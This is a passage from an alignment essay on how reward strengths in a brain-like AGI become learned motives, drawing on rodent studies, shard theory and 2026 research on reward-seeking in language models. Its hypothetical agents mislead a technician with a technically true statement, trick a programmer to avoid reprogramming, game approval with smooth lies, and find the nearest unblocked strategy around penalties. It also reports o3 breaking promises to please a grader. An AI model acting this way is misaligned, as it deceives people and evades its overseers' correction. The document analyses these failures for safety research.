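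Hunger seems to gate care rather than outweigh it, because it acts on the parenting neurons themselves. If hunger only outweighed care, a mouse would leave the pups to look for food. The mice don't seem to mistake pups for food either, because their hunger neurons became more active when they investigated a pup, whereas signs of food quiet those neurons. However, a closed gate alone wouldn't produce an attack, which is closer to g turning negative in the simplified formula.

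In *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour*, Jamieson and Kohl (2026) review related work, including this study, to which both contributed. They report that the influence runs in both directions, since the presence of pups can make hungry mice eat less. They also describe two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, one promoting care of infants and the other promoting attacks on them. Byrnes had guessed that the friend-or-enemy setting consists of such a pair, though he meant feelings towards others in general.

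The most hopeful finding for AGI designers is that experience with pups can keep hunger from disrupting care. Virgin females that have spent enough time with pups don't attack them when food runs out. Experience also makes stressed rats less likely to neglect pups. When threatened, mother mice will run towards an exposed pup and carry it to safety instead of fleeing. No one yet knows how repeated contact with pups blocks the effect of hunger, so programmers can't copy the mechanism.

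The other experiment tested what rats will give up to spare a neighbor pain. *Exploring rodent prosociality* (2025) describes how Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues (2020) gave rats a choice of two levers. Both delivered a sugar pellet, but one also shocked a rat in the next compartment. Rats of both sexes shifted towards the harmless lever. They were less inclined to avoid the harm when the harmful lever gave three pellets and the harmless one still gave one. Hess and colleagues later required a greater sacrifice by offering one lever that gave food and a shock and another that gave neither. Females tended to deliver more shocks than males.

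A fixed weight would explain the main result without any gate. Suppose a rat values a pellet at 1 point and a shock to its neighbor at −1.5. With one pellet on each lever, the harmless lever scores 1 and the harmful one −0.5, so the rat chooses the harmless lever. With three pellets on the harmful lever, that lever scores 1.5 and the rat chooses it instead. The rats might instead have attended less to their neighbor when there was more food, but we can't tell which explanation is right from their choices alone. *Rat behavior and dopamine release are modulated by conspecific distress* (2018) found that rats were less likely to press a lever when a sound warned of a shock to another rat, and even less likely when the shock was for themselves. Fixed weights could explain that too. An experiment by Bartal and colleagues (2014), cited in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, is better evidence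 for a gate, because rats freed a trapped rat only if they felt friendly towards it.

The experiments with mice and lever-pressing rats can't show when an AGI would stop caring, because its programmers would decide whether it had anything like hunger and whether that could affect its prosocial drive. Cao and colleagues suggest that attacking pups may help mice adapt when food is scarce, but that wouldn't give an AGI a reason to act similarly. How the rats traded pellets against shocks can't be used to predict how another species, let alone software, would make such a trade-off. Neither experiment tested whether animals learn to avoid noticing suffering, which might be the bigger risk in an agent that can plan what to think about. The mouse experiment still offers developers a practical warning, because watching well-fed females with pups would not have revealed that most of them would attack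 pups after six hours without food.

### Choosing which gates to keep

The simplest change to the human design is to fix the friend-or-enemy setting at "friend". The prosocial signal could then switch off but never turn negative, so the agent might be indifferent to the town but would not enjoy its suffering. It also could not come to see the engineer who kept halting the simulations as an enemy. Byrnes isn't worried that an agent without spite would let bullies win, since it could oppose them out of sympathy for their victims.

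He is more concerned that such an agent would misread other people's feelings. For example, it might miss the spite of a visitor who wanted to wreck the laboratory. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* suggests keeping spite at a very low level, perhaps only during training, or finding a way to read feelings that doesn't depend on having them. A little spite during training sounds risky, because the agent would be forming its other motives then. The second option seems preferable, if anyone can find such a method.

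Fixing the setting would deal with only one row of the table. The agent could still think of the residents as a demand curve, treat them as unimportant, or assume they are warm beside their wood stoves. Programmers could make it less likely to treat them as unimportant by keeping arousal within a narrow range. If arousal could never fall below 0.5, a wellbeing weight of 3 would be enough for the agent to take the town's heating seriously, and any higher weight would stop the overnight plan. But this works only while the agent is thinking of the residents as people.

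Byrnes's mild reward for attending to people is meant to help with this, but it might not be enough when the agent most needs it. If the agent loses 8 points by picturing the cold town and earns 1 for attending to people, it still gains 7 by thinking about something else. It could even collect the bonus by watching cheerful people elsewhere. A larger bonus might lead the agent to keep watching people suffer and get no work done.

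The brain can also force attention. When a spider scuttles into view, the brainstem directs our eyes and thoughts to it before we can choose, rather than rewarding us for looking. Programmers could try something similar by making the agent consider the affected people before it accepts any large plan. They would first have to find the agent's concepts of those people among everything it had learned, an unsolved problem that also stands in the way of Sympathy Reward.

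A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, could determine whose feelings count. The human version also responds to appealing animals. Byrnes is inclined to tune an AGI's classifier to people only and let animals benefit from people's wish to see them treated well. He acknowledges that people mostly want this when it requires no sacrifice from them. Many farmed animals would therefore benefit little.

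Even a perfect detector of faces and voices would not respond to the town, because the agent would not see or hear it. The agent's learned predictors would have to extend the signal from people in front of a camera to people it knew only from an electricity forecast. Programmers would also have to decide how long to keep correcting those predictors, and Byrnes is uncomfortable with both options. If they never stop, the agent keeps adjusting to the labels even when new technology, such as a convincing artificial face, eventually makes some of them wrong. If they do stop, the agent continues learning about the world, and what it learned earlier about who counts gradually loses its meaning. He leans towards continuing the corrections, partly because people already live with ongoing correction of this kind.

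Without a gate, suffering that the agent can affect could keep it from ever finishing its task. Suffering that it can't affect would not distort its choices, because it would lower the score of every plan equally. Suppose a day of design work scores 5 for the task and 2 for learning, and comforting one unhappy person scores 4 for wellbeing. With w3 at 2, comforting the person scores 8 in total and design work scores 7. There is always another unhappy person, so the agent would never finish the solar cell, even if cheap electricity would eventually do far more for the same people.

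Byrnes makes a similar point about human sympathy. Someone too eager to make one person feel better now may harm another person, or leave the first one worse off later. He considers this the main truth in psychologist Paul Bloom's *Against Empathy* (2016). An agent that could never set its concern aside might withhold bad news. It might also refuse a repair that would leave the town without heating for an hour but prevent a week-long failure in January, because the thought of people shivering would be vivid and immediate.

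It would also be easy to exploit. Anyone who wanted the furnace could get it by looking miserable, and people who often dealt with the agent would have a reason to feel worse, or at least pretend to. If the agent had come to care about teddy bears by mistake, a gate that could not close would make the mistake harder to correct.

Developers could perhaps let the agent ignore the town's residents while it works on a problem but require it to consider them when it chooses an action. It could forget them while solving an equation, as a surgeon forgets the patient's family during an operation, but the prosocial signal would have to switch back on before it acted. The agent would lose little useful concentration, and it would no longer be rewarded for ignoring the residents when it made a decision. But this would still depend on the agent's own account of whom the plan affected, and an agent that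 had learned to represent the residents only as a demand curve would report that the plan affected nobody.

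## How coded reward strengths become learned motives

Two copies of the solar-cell agent could run the same reward code, with the same weight on wellbeing and the same gates, and still make different decisions about the town's heating. The agent chooses using its value function, which contains only what earlier rewards have taught it. A copy whose work has often helped or hurt people may reject the overnight plan at once, while a copy that has worked only on simulations may have learned nothing that would make it reject the plan.

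### Which thought gets the credit

Credit assignment is the process by which a reward changes how much the agent likes the concepts that were active when the reward arrived. Byrnes thinks that in the brain, at least to a first approximation, whatever thought is active gets the credit. Suppose the agent helps a technician repair a furnace for the first time.

1. The agent thinks of helping. The idea is new, so the value function estimates that it is worth 0.
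2. The agent helps, the technician is relieved, and the reward function pays 5.
3. The value function compares the reward with its estimate and finds an error of 5.
4. It corrects part of the error. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of helping rises by a tenth of 5, to 0.5.
5. Next time the error is 4.5, so the value rises by 0.45, to 0.95.

In symbols, where α is the learning rate:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

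The weight in the code affects only the size of the reward in step 2. Everything else depends on what happens to the agent and what it is thinking at the time.

Timing matters a great deal because blame goes to whatever the agent is thinking about when the blame is assigned. Byrnes imagines walking down the street, thinking about last night's television, when somebody punches him in the back. His attention has to jump to the punch before his brain assigns the blame, or he will dread the television show. The solar-cell agent might not learn until the next morning, while it is reading about silicon, that the town went cold. Unless the news makes it think about the overnight plan again, the blame will go to silicon instead of the plan.

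Evolution solved one version of this problem. Nausea makes an animal dislike whatever it tasted a few hours earlier, apparently because neurons that represent tastes stay in a special state for hours after they fire. Programmers could try something similar, but they would have to know roughly how long each kind of harm takes to appear.

The wiring also limits what the agent can learn. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that precedes a shock and to feel sick at a taste that precedes illness, but they don't easily learn to freeze at a taste or feel sick at a sound. Byrnes suggests that the brain's nausea predictor may receive information about tastes but not sounds. Similarly, a wellbeing predictor that received only camera images could never learn to respond to an electricity forecast.

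An agent can assign credit for a reward only to concepts it already has. In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes describes someone who is punched by Tessa, mistakes her for her identical twin Jessa, and is nervous around Jessa from then on. Similarly, an agent that has no concept of wellbeing yet might credit smiles for its first wellbeing rewards. By the time it learns the concept, smiles may already predict the reward so well that there is little error left to correct, which psychologists call blocking. The concept of wellbeing would then gain credit mainly from cases where smiles are a poor guide to wellbeing, such as when someone who is freezing smiles politely.

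Credit assignment can also turn a means into an end. When Byrnes first had a smartphone, he took it out of his pocket to check Twitter. After a while he was reaching for it without knowing why. The agent may likewise start running simulations to satisfy its curiosity and come to like running them. If its developers then switched curiosity off in the code, it would still like running them until later experience wore that liking away.

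### Small rewards that arrive often

Suppose that during training, curiosity produces a reward of 0.1 on 10,000 occasions, while the prosocial drive produces a reward of 5 on 50 occasions. Each prosocial reward is fifty times larger, but curiosity produces a total reward of 1,000, compared with only 250 for the prosocial drive.

Under the rule above, a concept's value approaches the average reward that follows it, so the value of looking something up cannot rise above 0.1, however often it is rewarded. With a learning rate of 0.01, fifty rewards would bring the value of helping to about 2. That is well short of the 5 in the code but still twenty times the value of looking something up, so it does not follow that the agent now cares four times as much about curiosity.

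Total reward matters more in a learner that strengthens a habit a little with every reward, as some reinforcement learning methods roughly do, than in one that estimates an average. Frequency also matters in an averaging learner, because frequent rewards tend to come from many different situations. The 10,000 curiosity rewards might involve furnaces, libraries, simulations and conversations, so that almost any plan reminds the agent of something it enjoyed finding out. If all 50 prosocial rewards came from helping technicians, the value function would have little basis for judging a plan that affects a town the agent has never seen.

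Developers who noticed the imbalance might quadruple the prosocial weight, so that each prosocial reward was worth 20 and each drive's rewards totaled 1,000. The value of helping a technician would then reach about 8 after fifty rewards, but the agent would have learned nothing more about towns. Rewards from a wider range of people and situations would probably help more than a larger weight.

The effect of changing a weight later depends on how the programmers build the value function. If they train a single estimate on the combined reward, a new weight has no effect until new rewards arrive. Byrnes prefers a separate Thought Assessor for each drive, with the Steering Subsystem combining their estimates. A new weight then changes the agent's decisions immediately, much as nausea makes even the thought of cake unpleasant. But the weight can only multiply what the assessor has learned, so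 making it 100 times larger has no effect if the wellbeing assessor predicts a harm of 0 for the cold town.

### Why sounding honest is easier to learn than honesty

Suppose the engineer's approval is worth 5 points, and she approves of 70 percent of the agent's honest statements and 95 percent of its honest-sounding ones. With enough experience, the value of honesty approaches 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, and that of sounding honest approaches 0.95 × 5 = 4.75.

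These averages understate the problem, because most honest statements also sound honest. Suppose two-thirds of them do and the rest sound evasive, perhaps because the truth is complicated. If the engineer judges only by how a statement sounds, the following rewards would produce the same 70 percent.

| Statement | How often she approves | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Truth that sounds honest | 95% | 4.75 |
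| Lie that sounds honest | 95% | 4.75 |
| Truth that sounds evasive | 20% | 1 |

Honesty itself adds no reward here, and averages 3.5 only because it so often occurs alongside the quality that brings approval. An agent that can tell the two apart will learn to prefer a smooth lie to an awkward truth by 3.75 points.

This is why Byrnes claims, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, that coming across as honest is easier to learn than honesty. How honest the agent seems affects its listener's reaction within seconds, so any agent that learns to predict conversations will form a concept of seeming honest. Whether a statement was true may not matter to anyone for months, and by then the agent is thinking about something else.

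A larger reward would make things worse. If approval were worth 10 points, the two averages would rise to 7 and 9.5, doubling the gap between them to 2.5. The engineer could help by approving of awkward truths as often as smooth ones, but at the original reward smooth lies would still earn 4.75 unless she could recognize them.

Byrnes expects the agent to learn the problematic kinds of approval-seeking before the honest ones. He therefore doubts that programmers could avoid this problem by stepping in to preserve the good motive before the agent discovers dishonest ways to win approval.

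### Motives that form early

Early motives are more likely to last under a rival account called shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in *The shard theory of human values* (2022). Like Byrnes, they assume that most of the brain learns from scratch under the influence of hardwired rewards. But they expect this learning to produce many shards rather than a single, increasingly accurate estimate of reward. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in particular situations.

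In shard theory's main example, a baby happens to drink some juice, and the reward strengthens whatever led to it, such as reaching for juice in plain view. At first this learned influence, called a shard, is little more than a reflex. As the child learns more about the world, the shard begins to favor plans, such as going to the kitchen where the juice is. An adult has many shards, and decisions depend on which ones are active and how strongly each supports a plan.

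Shards can help themselves persist because they influence the agent's actions, and therefore which rewards it receives. Byrnes's example of a person who refuses an addictive drug illustrates the same mechanism.

The two accounts differ on how long the order of training affects an agent's motives. One copy of the solar-cell agent might spend its first year earning mostly prosocial rewards and its second earning mostly rewards for curiosity and the task, while another copy has the two years in reverse. Both then spend ten years with the same mixture of rewards. Shard theory suggests that the copies would remain different, because the first would have avoided many of the experiences that might have taught it to neglect people. Byrnes expects continued learning to bring an agent's motives closer to the reward function, so on his account the copies should grow more alike, unless they avoid the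 relevant experiences or somebody stops the learning.

The example of honesty suggests how strong an early motive would have to be. Suppose the agent has only ever told the truth, and has learned that smooth truths earn 4.75 points and awkward ones earn 1. If it divides the credit between being honest and sounding honest, it values the first at 1 and the second at 3.75. It then prefers a smooth truth to a smooth lie, but it prefers a smooth lie to an awkward truth by 2.75 points. Once it starts lying, it learns that smooth lies earn as much as smooth truths, and honesty loses the little credit it had. The early liking for honesty would have to be worth more than 3.75 points to keep the agent from starting to lie.

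Shard theory also gives some reason to worry about the intended drive. A new agent can earn curiosity rewards almost immediately, since everything surprises it, but it can't earn reward for people's wellbeing until it has some concept of people and their feelings. If the earliest motives tend to last, this order favors curiosity.

Some modelling of language models also suggests that starting points matter. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" effects, in which a model's dispositions before reinforcement learning influence what it learns. For example, if a model tells the truth nine times in ten and truth and lies earn the same reward, truth-telling is rewarded nine times as often as lying. But a toy model can't show whether this initial advantage would last through years of learning in an agent that actively looks for better plans.

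### Keep correcting the motive or stop

If continued learning can wear away a good motive, developers might want to stop the learning once the motive looks right. Byrnes discusses this option in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. Over-sculpting means correcting the agent's motives until they fit the reward function so closely that they reflect its mistakes. For example, if human feedback is part of the reward, the agent may kidnap people's families to force good feedback. Under-sculpting means correcting the motives too little, so they stay wherever early experience happened to leave them.

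Suppose the engineer has raised the value of honesty to 4.5. The agent then develops some physics she can't follow, and she approves of only 40 percent of its true statements about it, for an average reward of 2. With a learning rate of 0.01, a hundred such statements lower the value of honesty to about 2.9. The engineer's reactions are still sincere, but they are no longer a good guide to honesty, so the agent's motive to be honest weakens.

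If the developers stop the corrections, honesty keeps its value of 4.5. But the agent keeps learning about the world, and the concept the value is attached to changes. Byrnes compares this to a religious person who lives to get into heaven and then stops believing in it. Similarly, an agent might want to do whatever its supervisor wants and believe she has a single consistent set of wishes. Later it learns that her wishes conflict, depend on the situation, and come from a brain made of neurons. It's not obvious what the agent should then do to pursue its old goal.

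The change could also come without warning. Byrnes imagines an agent that is scrupulously helpful for seven years, then reads a philosophy book and becomes convinced that everything is conscious. As it adapts its values to the new theory, it stops valuing human lives more than rocks.

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* calls this the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". Programmers would also have to choose whether to keep correcting the predictors of whose feelings count. Byrnes says he kept rejecting one plan because the corrections would continue and the next because they would stop. He leans towards continuing them, partly because he hopes that an agent with good motives would use foresight to preserve those motives, and that an agent that mainly thinks and talks to people would encounter fewer disruptive technologies at first. But he adds that hard thinking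 alone could severely change the agent's concepts.

The simplest compromise is to set the learning rate for all motives to zero after a certain time. Byrnes thinks this is too crude and that programmers might do better to block particular kinds of correction in particular situations, though they would still need to know which corrections were harmful. An agent can also have both problems at once. For example, its liking for approval could fit the engineer's weaknesses perfectly while its idea of wellbeing is years out of date.

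Stopping the corrections would not make an agent kind either. Byrnes once drew a general connection between under-sculpting and kindness, but now thinks that under-sculpting by itself produces things like phobias and risk aversion. For example, someone bitten by a dog in childhood may fear dogs for life, because they avoid dogs and so never have the experiences that would correct the fear.

A value function that predicted reward perfectly would also be dangerous, because it would give a high score to any workable plan for seizing control of the reward signal (wireheading). The motive "I like it when reward arrives" also fits every reward the agent has ever received, whatever its programmers meant to encourage. Developers therefore want a value function that predicts reward incorrectly in certain cases, such as when it evaluates wireheading plans.

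### From disliking confusion to pride in honesty

To give an agent a lasting motive for honesty, Byrnes prefers to start from something the agent innately likes rather than from its admiration for other people. In his example of a proud wine expert, the pride can begin with admiring friends who think highly of wine (the person-first route) or with loving wine oneself (the desire-first route). He prefers the desire-first route because sounding honest works better than being honest on the person-first route.

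Honesty would start from an innate dislike of confusion and delight in understanding. This drive isn't prosocial, and it wouldn't be enough to prevent lying, because an agent can lie without being confused. For example, it could enjoy working out the truth about a solar cell and then tell the engineer something else.

Byrnes suggests two ways in which the dislike of confusion might become social. In the first, the agent meets or reads about people who explain things clearly. It finds their explanations exciting, and the excitement turns into admiration. Approval Reward then makes it pleasant to imagine how such people would see the agent, so it takes pride in being clear and truthful too. The engineer no longer controls the standard, because the agent chose whom to admire based on a quality it already liked.

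The second mechanism is a kind of crosstalk between thoughts. When the agent shares an insight, its own delight colors its impression of how the listener feels, so sharing is rewarding even if the listener is only politely interested. Byrnes used to attribute this to a mistaken belief that other people share one's tastes. That would be a weak foundation, because an intelligent agent would correct the mistake. He now leans towards an explanation that doesn't depend on a false belief, but he is unsure of the details and considers the question very important.

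He thinks compassion may develop in a similar way. People learn from experience that it's good to have compassionate friends, come to admire compassion, and then take pride in showing it themselves.

In the earlier example, pride would have to add more than 3.75 points to an awkward truth before the agent preferred it to a smooth lie. A strong enough dislike of confusion might eventually supply that much. The prosocial weight in the code would not change, but the motive that developers wanted would be stronger because another drive now supported it.

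This is hard to reconcile with Byrnes's proposal to turn curiosity off once the agent is competent. An agent without curiosity would still avoid confusion when it got in the way of a goal, but it would lose the delight in understanding that is supposed to give rise to the pride. If developers turned curiosity off too early, the pride might never form. If they turned it off later and kept correcting the agent's motives, the pride might fade because the reward that had supported it would be gone.

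Real people would still have to take part, since the agent is supposed to share its insights with them. Byrnes also thinks that wanting their approval has some benefits, such as respect for democratic fairness, although it also leads to flattery. He describes the result as a messy balance of motives.

The evidence for the desire-first route is thin. It comes mostly from Byrnes's reflections on his own scrupulous honesty and his urge to share whatever he has figured out. Many people are curious without being especially honest, so something else must affect the outcome. Byrnes also wonders whether such a convoluted mechanism could keep working amid new technologies and extreme differences in power. He plans to compare his theory with personality research to find out how differences in innate drives lead to different adult motives. That seems sensible, because a programmer would need to know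 why the route works in some people and fails in others.

### What reinforcement learning has done to language models

Nobody can yet observe a brain-like AGI acquiring its motives, but several 2026 studies examine how reinforcement learning changes the behavior of language models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studies reward-seeking, which it defines as the degree to which a model bases its behavior on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's answers.

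Reward-seeking is easy to confuse with reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, mentions the boat in a racing game that went round in circles to collect points. The boat was hacking its reward, but it had no concept of reward and so couldn't seek it. A model that decides against cheating because a grader would probably notice is seeking reward without hacking it, and its behavior looks exactly as the developers intended.

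Because good behavior can have either motive, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about their graders. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded completing tasks and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If both copies followed the grader's supposed preference, it was influencing them more than the leadership's.

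They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. In one test, the model had promised to be honest but could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
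| Later | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader made a difference of 16 percentage points in the earlier version and 78 in the later one. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader rose during training, while preferences between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little.

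They had first checked the method on three models that they had trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right authority each time. An earlier version of the method, which described only one authority's wishes, had failed this check. For example, a model trained to please the leadership read that European law required a certain style and concluded that the leadership must want it too.

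These results fit Byrnes's expectation that longer training produces motives closer to what generates the reward. They also give some reason to doubt that an early motive will protect itself, although this run included no safety training that might have given honesty a strong start. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of coding tasks they tested, and the size of the trend varied between sets. They also suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in general, because both sets reduced promise-breaking in the earlier version.

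The effect doesn't appear in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, but did not find it. We don't yet know which features of the training determine whether reinforcement learning makes a model more sensitive to its grader.

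Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, addresses that question. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more or less common during training, and tests it on different models and training methods. The paper predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

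Variety could have this effect because it shrinks the share of rewards that any narrow trick can earn. Suppose a model gets 1,000 rewards spread evenly over 10 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can earn at most 100 of them, while the habit of working out what the grader wants could earn all 1,000. With 100 kinds of task, each trick can earn at most 10, but the general habit could still earn all 1,000. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which reward-seeking comes to dominate if there is enough variety, even if it is very rare at the start. Frequent small curiosity rewards have a similar advantage over rare prosocial ones, because they occur in more of the situations the agent encounters.

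A trait can also spread without earning anything itself. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, describes how this happens in language models. Its predictions closely matched the changes they measured during training. In its simplest form, the equation is:

change in a trait's average = covariance of trait and reward ÷ average reward

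The covariance is positive if answers with the trait tend to earn more reward. Suppose 20 of a model's 100 answers use flattery and earn 0.8 on average, while the other 80 earn 0.5. The average reward is 0.56 and the covariance is 0.048, so the share of flattering answers rises by about 0.086, from 20 percent to almost 29 percent. The share would rise even if the flattery did not cause the higher reward.

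The same arithmetic can work against an intended drive even when that drive gives reward exactly as designed. In the story of the booked furnace, asking first earns 7 points and lying earns 14 when every drive has a weight of 1. If the agent starts by doing each half the time, one update of this kind reduces asking to a third of the time. The prosocial term has rewarded every honest request and penalized every lie, but the agent has become less honest because the other drives rewarded lying more.

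It is uncertain how far this applies to a brain-like agent. A language model has read about graders, honesty and promises before reinforcement learning begins, whereas a brain-like agent would have to discover those concepts while rewards were already shaping its motives. The o3 experiments also measured sensitivity to an outside grader, but the intended drive might respond to the agent's own beliefs about how people feel. A test built around beliefs about graders might not detect an agent that had learned to satisfy that kind of reward too closely.

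## How a stronger motive can get around the intended one

Suppose the solar-cell agent has learned a real dislike of deceit, and its developers have made that dislike strong. It still wants the furnace that another team has booked. Asking the team would get it a few hours, worth 6 points, while having the furnace all week is worth 15. Any plan that the agent recognizes as deceitful loses 20 points.

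1. The agent thinks of telling the technician that the other team has agreed. It recognizes this as a lie, so the plan totals −5 and the agent drops it.
2. The agent still wants the furnace for the week, so similar plans keep coming to mind.
3. It thinks of telling the technician that nobody on the other team has objected. This is true, because nobody has asked them. The agent learned its concept of deceit mostly from false statements, so the plan loses nothing and totals 15.
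4. The plan beats asking the team, so the agent sends the message and gets the furnace.

The technician ends up with the same false belief they would have had if the agent had lied. Raising the penalty from 20 to 2,000 would make no difference, because the agent never applies it to the second plan.

*The technical alignment problem* describes a similar sequence in an agent that wants to cure cancer and sees its programmer opening her laptop. Letting her reprogram it would make a cure less likely, so the agent rejects that idea. Tricking her would let it continue working toward a cure, so it keeps that idea and starts planning the details.

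AI safety researchers call this the nearest unblocked strategy problem. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains that when a penalty rules out an agent's favorite plan, its next choice may be the most similar plan that avoids the penalty. In the main example, an AI built to make people happy eventually thinks of giving them heroin. When its programmers penalize that, it considers cocaine. As they widen the ban, it considers paying humans to administer the drugs, and then an advertising campaign. Each patch works until the AI becomes capable of something new. Once it is too capable for anyone to edit, it thinks of altering people's brains to produce their own opiates.

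The substitutes tend to be attractive as well as available. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out that the banned behavior was probably worth a lot to the AI, and a similar behavior may be worth nearly as much.

The problem arises when an agent chooses plans by their results and the world is too complicated for anyone to list all the alternative plans. In tic-tac-toe, a programmer could ban the center square and check that no other square served the same purpose. Nobody can check every chemical, or every sentence that might mislead a technician.

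Better planning makes the problem worse. Suppose the agent recognizes 99 percent of deceitful plans, and its mistakes are independent of one another. If it thinks of 5 such plans, the chance that at least one escapes the penalty is about 5 percent. If it thinks of 500, the chance is over 99 percent, and an average of five will escape, so the agent can choose the most rewarding of them.

In the comments on Arbital's page, Paul Christiano doubted that sensible developers would build an AI to maximize something and then add penalties for bad solutions, because that approach looks hopeless. A brain-like agent would at least have a learned concept of deceit, which should cover many cases that no programmer thought to list. But it would still search for plans with high valence, and that search can find gaps in a learned concept too.

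### Wanting results and caring how to get them

Byrnes argued in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021) that an agent could avoid seeking power if it had desires about its own conduct as well as about outcomes. He was responding to the view that very capable AIs will care only about how the future turns out.

One argument for that view involves a restaurant customer who pays a cent to swap pineapple pizza for mushroom, then another cent to swap back. If the customer cares only about which pizza they end up with, they are wasting money, and a competent agent would stop. But if they enjoy making the waiter run back and forth, they are getting entertainment for their money. Competence alone therefore doesn't rule out desires about what happens along the way.

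Byrnes doubts that an agent could be corrigible if it only had desires about outcomes. Even an AI that wanted whatever future its overseer would prefer might resist being switched off, then take her brain apart to find out exactly what she preferred. So the paperclip-making agent he sketches also checks whether humans remain in control. An agent built the same way to work on solar cells could spend years on difficult research but would reject a plan to copy itself to a server its developers couldn't reach.

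He points out that people have both kinds of desire and have still invented rocket engines. An agent with no desires about the future would be safer, but he expects that it would achieve little and that a less cautious company would soon build a better one. He accepts that an agent with both kinds of desire would unavoidably be somewhat less effective than one that cared only about results.

Byrnes is less sure what would happen when a concept such as "humans remain in control" no longer clearly applied. The agent might notice that things which usually occur together no longer did, then rate the plan lower or ask a person. The message to the technician would be a good test, since honest statements usually leave people with true beliefs but this one doesn't. Byrnes says this suggestion doesn't settle the question.

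One commenter found the proposal too abstract to criticize and said that if Byrnes thought it worked, he should express "the humans remain in control" mathematically for a toy world, as researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had tried to do with corrigibility. The demand is reasonable because the proposal depends on a score that nobody knows how to calculate. Nayebi's theorems about waiting for approval have since met part of this demand, but they use reward terms that the programmers have already defined.

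### Changing the norms instead of breaking them

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes worries that an agent's desires about outcomes might prevail even if the agent never broke a rule. He presents this worry as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist, both of whom represent his own thinking.

The pessimist imagines an agent whose Sympathy Reward gives it a lasting desire for people to feel bliss, and whose Approval Reward makes it respect social norms. Today's norms forbid drugging people without their consent. But norms change, and a very influential agent would help change them. It might gradually lead society to accept ways of producing the bliss it wants people to feel, perhaps without intending to.

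Suppose people's tolerance for artificial happiness is 10 out of 100. Each month, the agent proposes something at most 1 point beyond what people accept, and each proposal raises their tolerance by 1 point. Tolerance reaches 100 in seven and a half years, though no single proposal would have shocked anyone.

The optimist objects that this treats the agent's concern for its conduct as stupid and short-sighted. An agent that cared about respecting people would notice that its proposals were transforming their values and see that as bad. The pessimist replies that human culture has drifted with hardly any forethought. The optimist answers that nobody is in charge of human culture, whereas a single superintelligent AI could plan ahead.

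The pessimist then accuses the optimist of being inconsistent, since conduct desires were supposed to be safe because they are not about the future, but now they have to protect it. The optimist answers that Approval Reward produces both kinds of desire. An agent could see its life as a story in which its character includes both being kind today and helping to bring about a good future. The pessimist still expects the two to conflict at times, and sees no guarantee that concern for the future would then be strong enough. Byrnes once thought the problem was unsolvable in principle. He now concludes that it is not, but that it could well happen in practice.

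The optimist is probably right that a capable agent could detect such a trend, but it might not look for one, since agents can learn to avoid thoughts that would spoil an attractive plan. Its concern could also take the wrong form. An agent that wants to avoid manipulating people's norms itself has a reason to stop making the proposals, but one that wants those norms to stay free of manipulation by anyone has a reason to seek power again, so that it can control advertisers, politicians and rival AIs.

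The agent also needs a standard for judging the change. All 90 proposals pass if the agent judges them by current norms. It would eventually refuse if it used the norms it started with, but an agent whose training ended in 1750 might then have refused to help abolish slavery. Byrnes calls this the value drift dilemma, and he again leans towards leaving the agent's values open to change.

### Is there a safe middle strength?

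The optimist also argues more generally that an extremely strong Sympathy Reward makes the agent pursue bliss ruthlessly and an extremely weak one has no effect, so there should be a range of strengths in between at which sympathy matters without overriding all other drives. The pessimist accepts this argument, while considering it less than conclusive, but complains that nobody knows where the range is.

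The argument is weaker than either of them suggests. Suppose the agent has three plans. Each plan's total score is its score on the agent's other motives plus s times its score for people's happiness, where s is the strength of Sympathy Reward.

| Plan | Other motives | People's happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on with the solar cell | 10 | 0 |
| Help people in ways they agree to | 8 | 4 |
| Drug everyone | −50 | 100 |

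The agent keeps working on the solar cell if s is below 0.5, helps people if s is between 0.5 and about 0.6, and drugs everyone if s is higher. The middle range is narrow, and the agent's choice changes abruptly at each end. Its behavior might seem to change gradually over many small decisions, because they would switch at different values of s. Developers could easily mistake this gradual change for a warning system, but the decision to drug everyone might switch only once.

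The middle range of s, where the agent helps people in ways they agree to, may disappear as the agent becomes more capable. Suppose it invents a better drug that raises the happiness score of the last plan from 100 to 1,000. It then carries on with the solar cell when s is below 0.06 and drugs everyone when s is above 0.06, so no value of s makes it help people in ways they agree to. In this example, the middle range disappears once the drug's score passes 120. The two extremes show only that the agent's behavior must change somewhere between them, not that it passes through a middle stage. Similarly, at ordinary pressure, ice melts before it becomes a gas as it warms, but frozen carbon dioxide turns directly into gas.

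Capping the happiness score would help far more than careful tuning. If no plan could score above 5 for happiness, the agent would help people at any strength between 0.5 and 58, no matter how good its drugs became.

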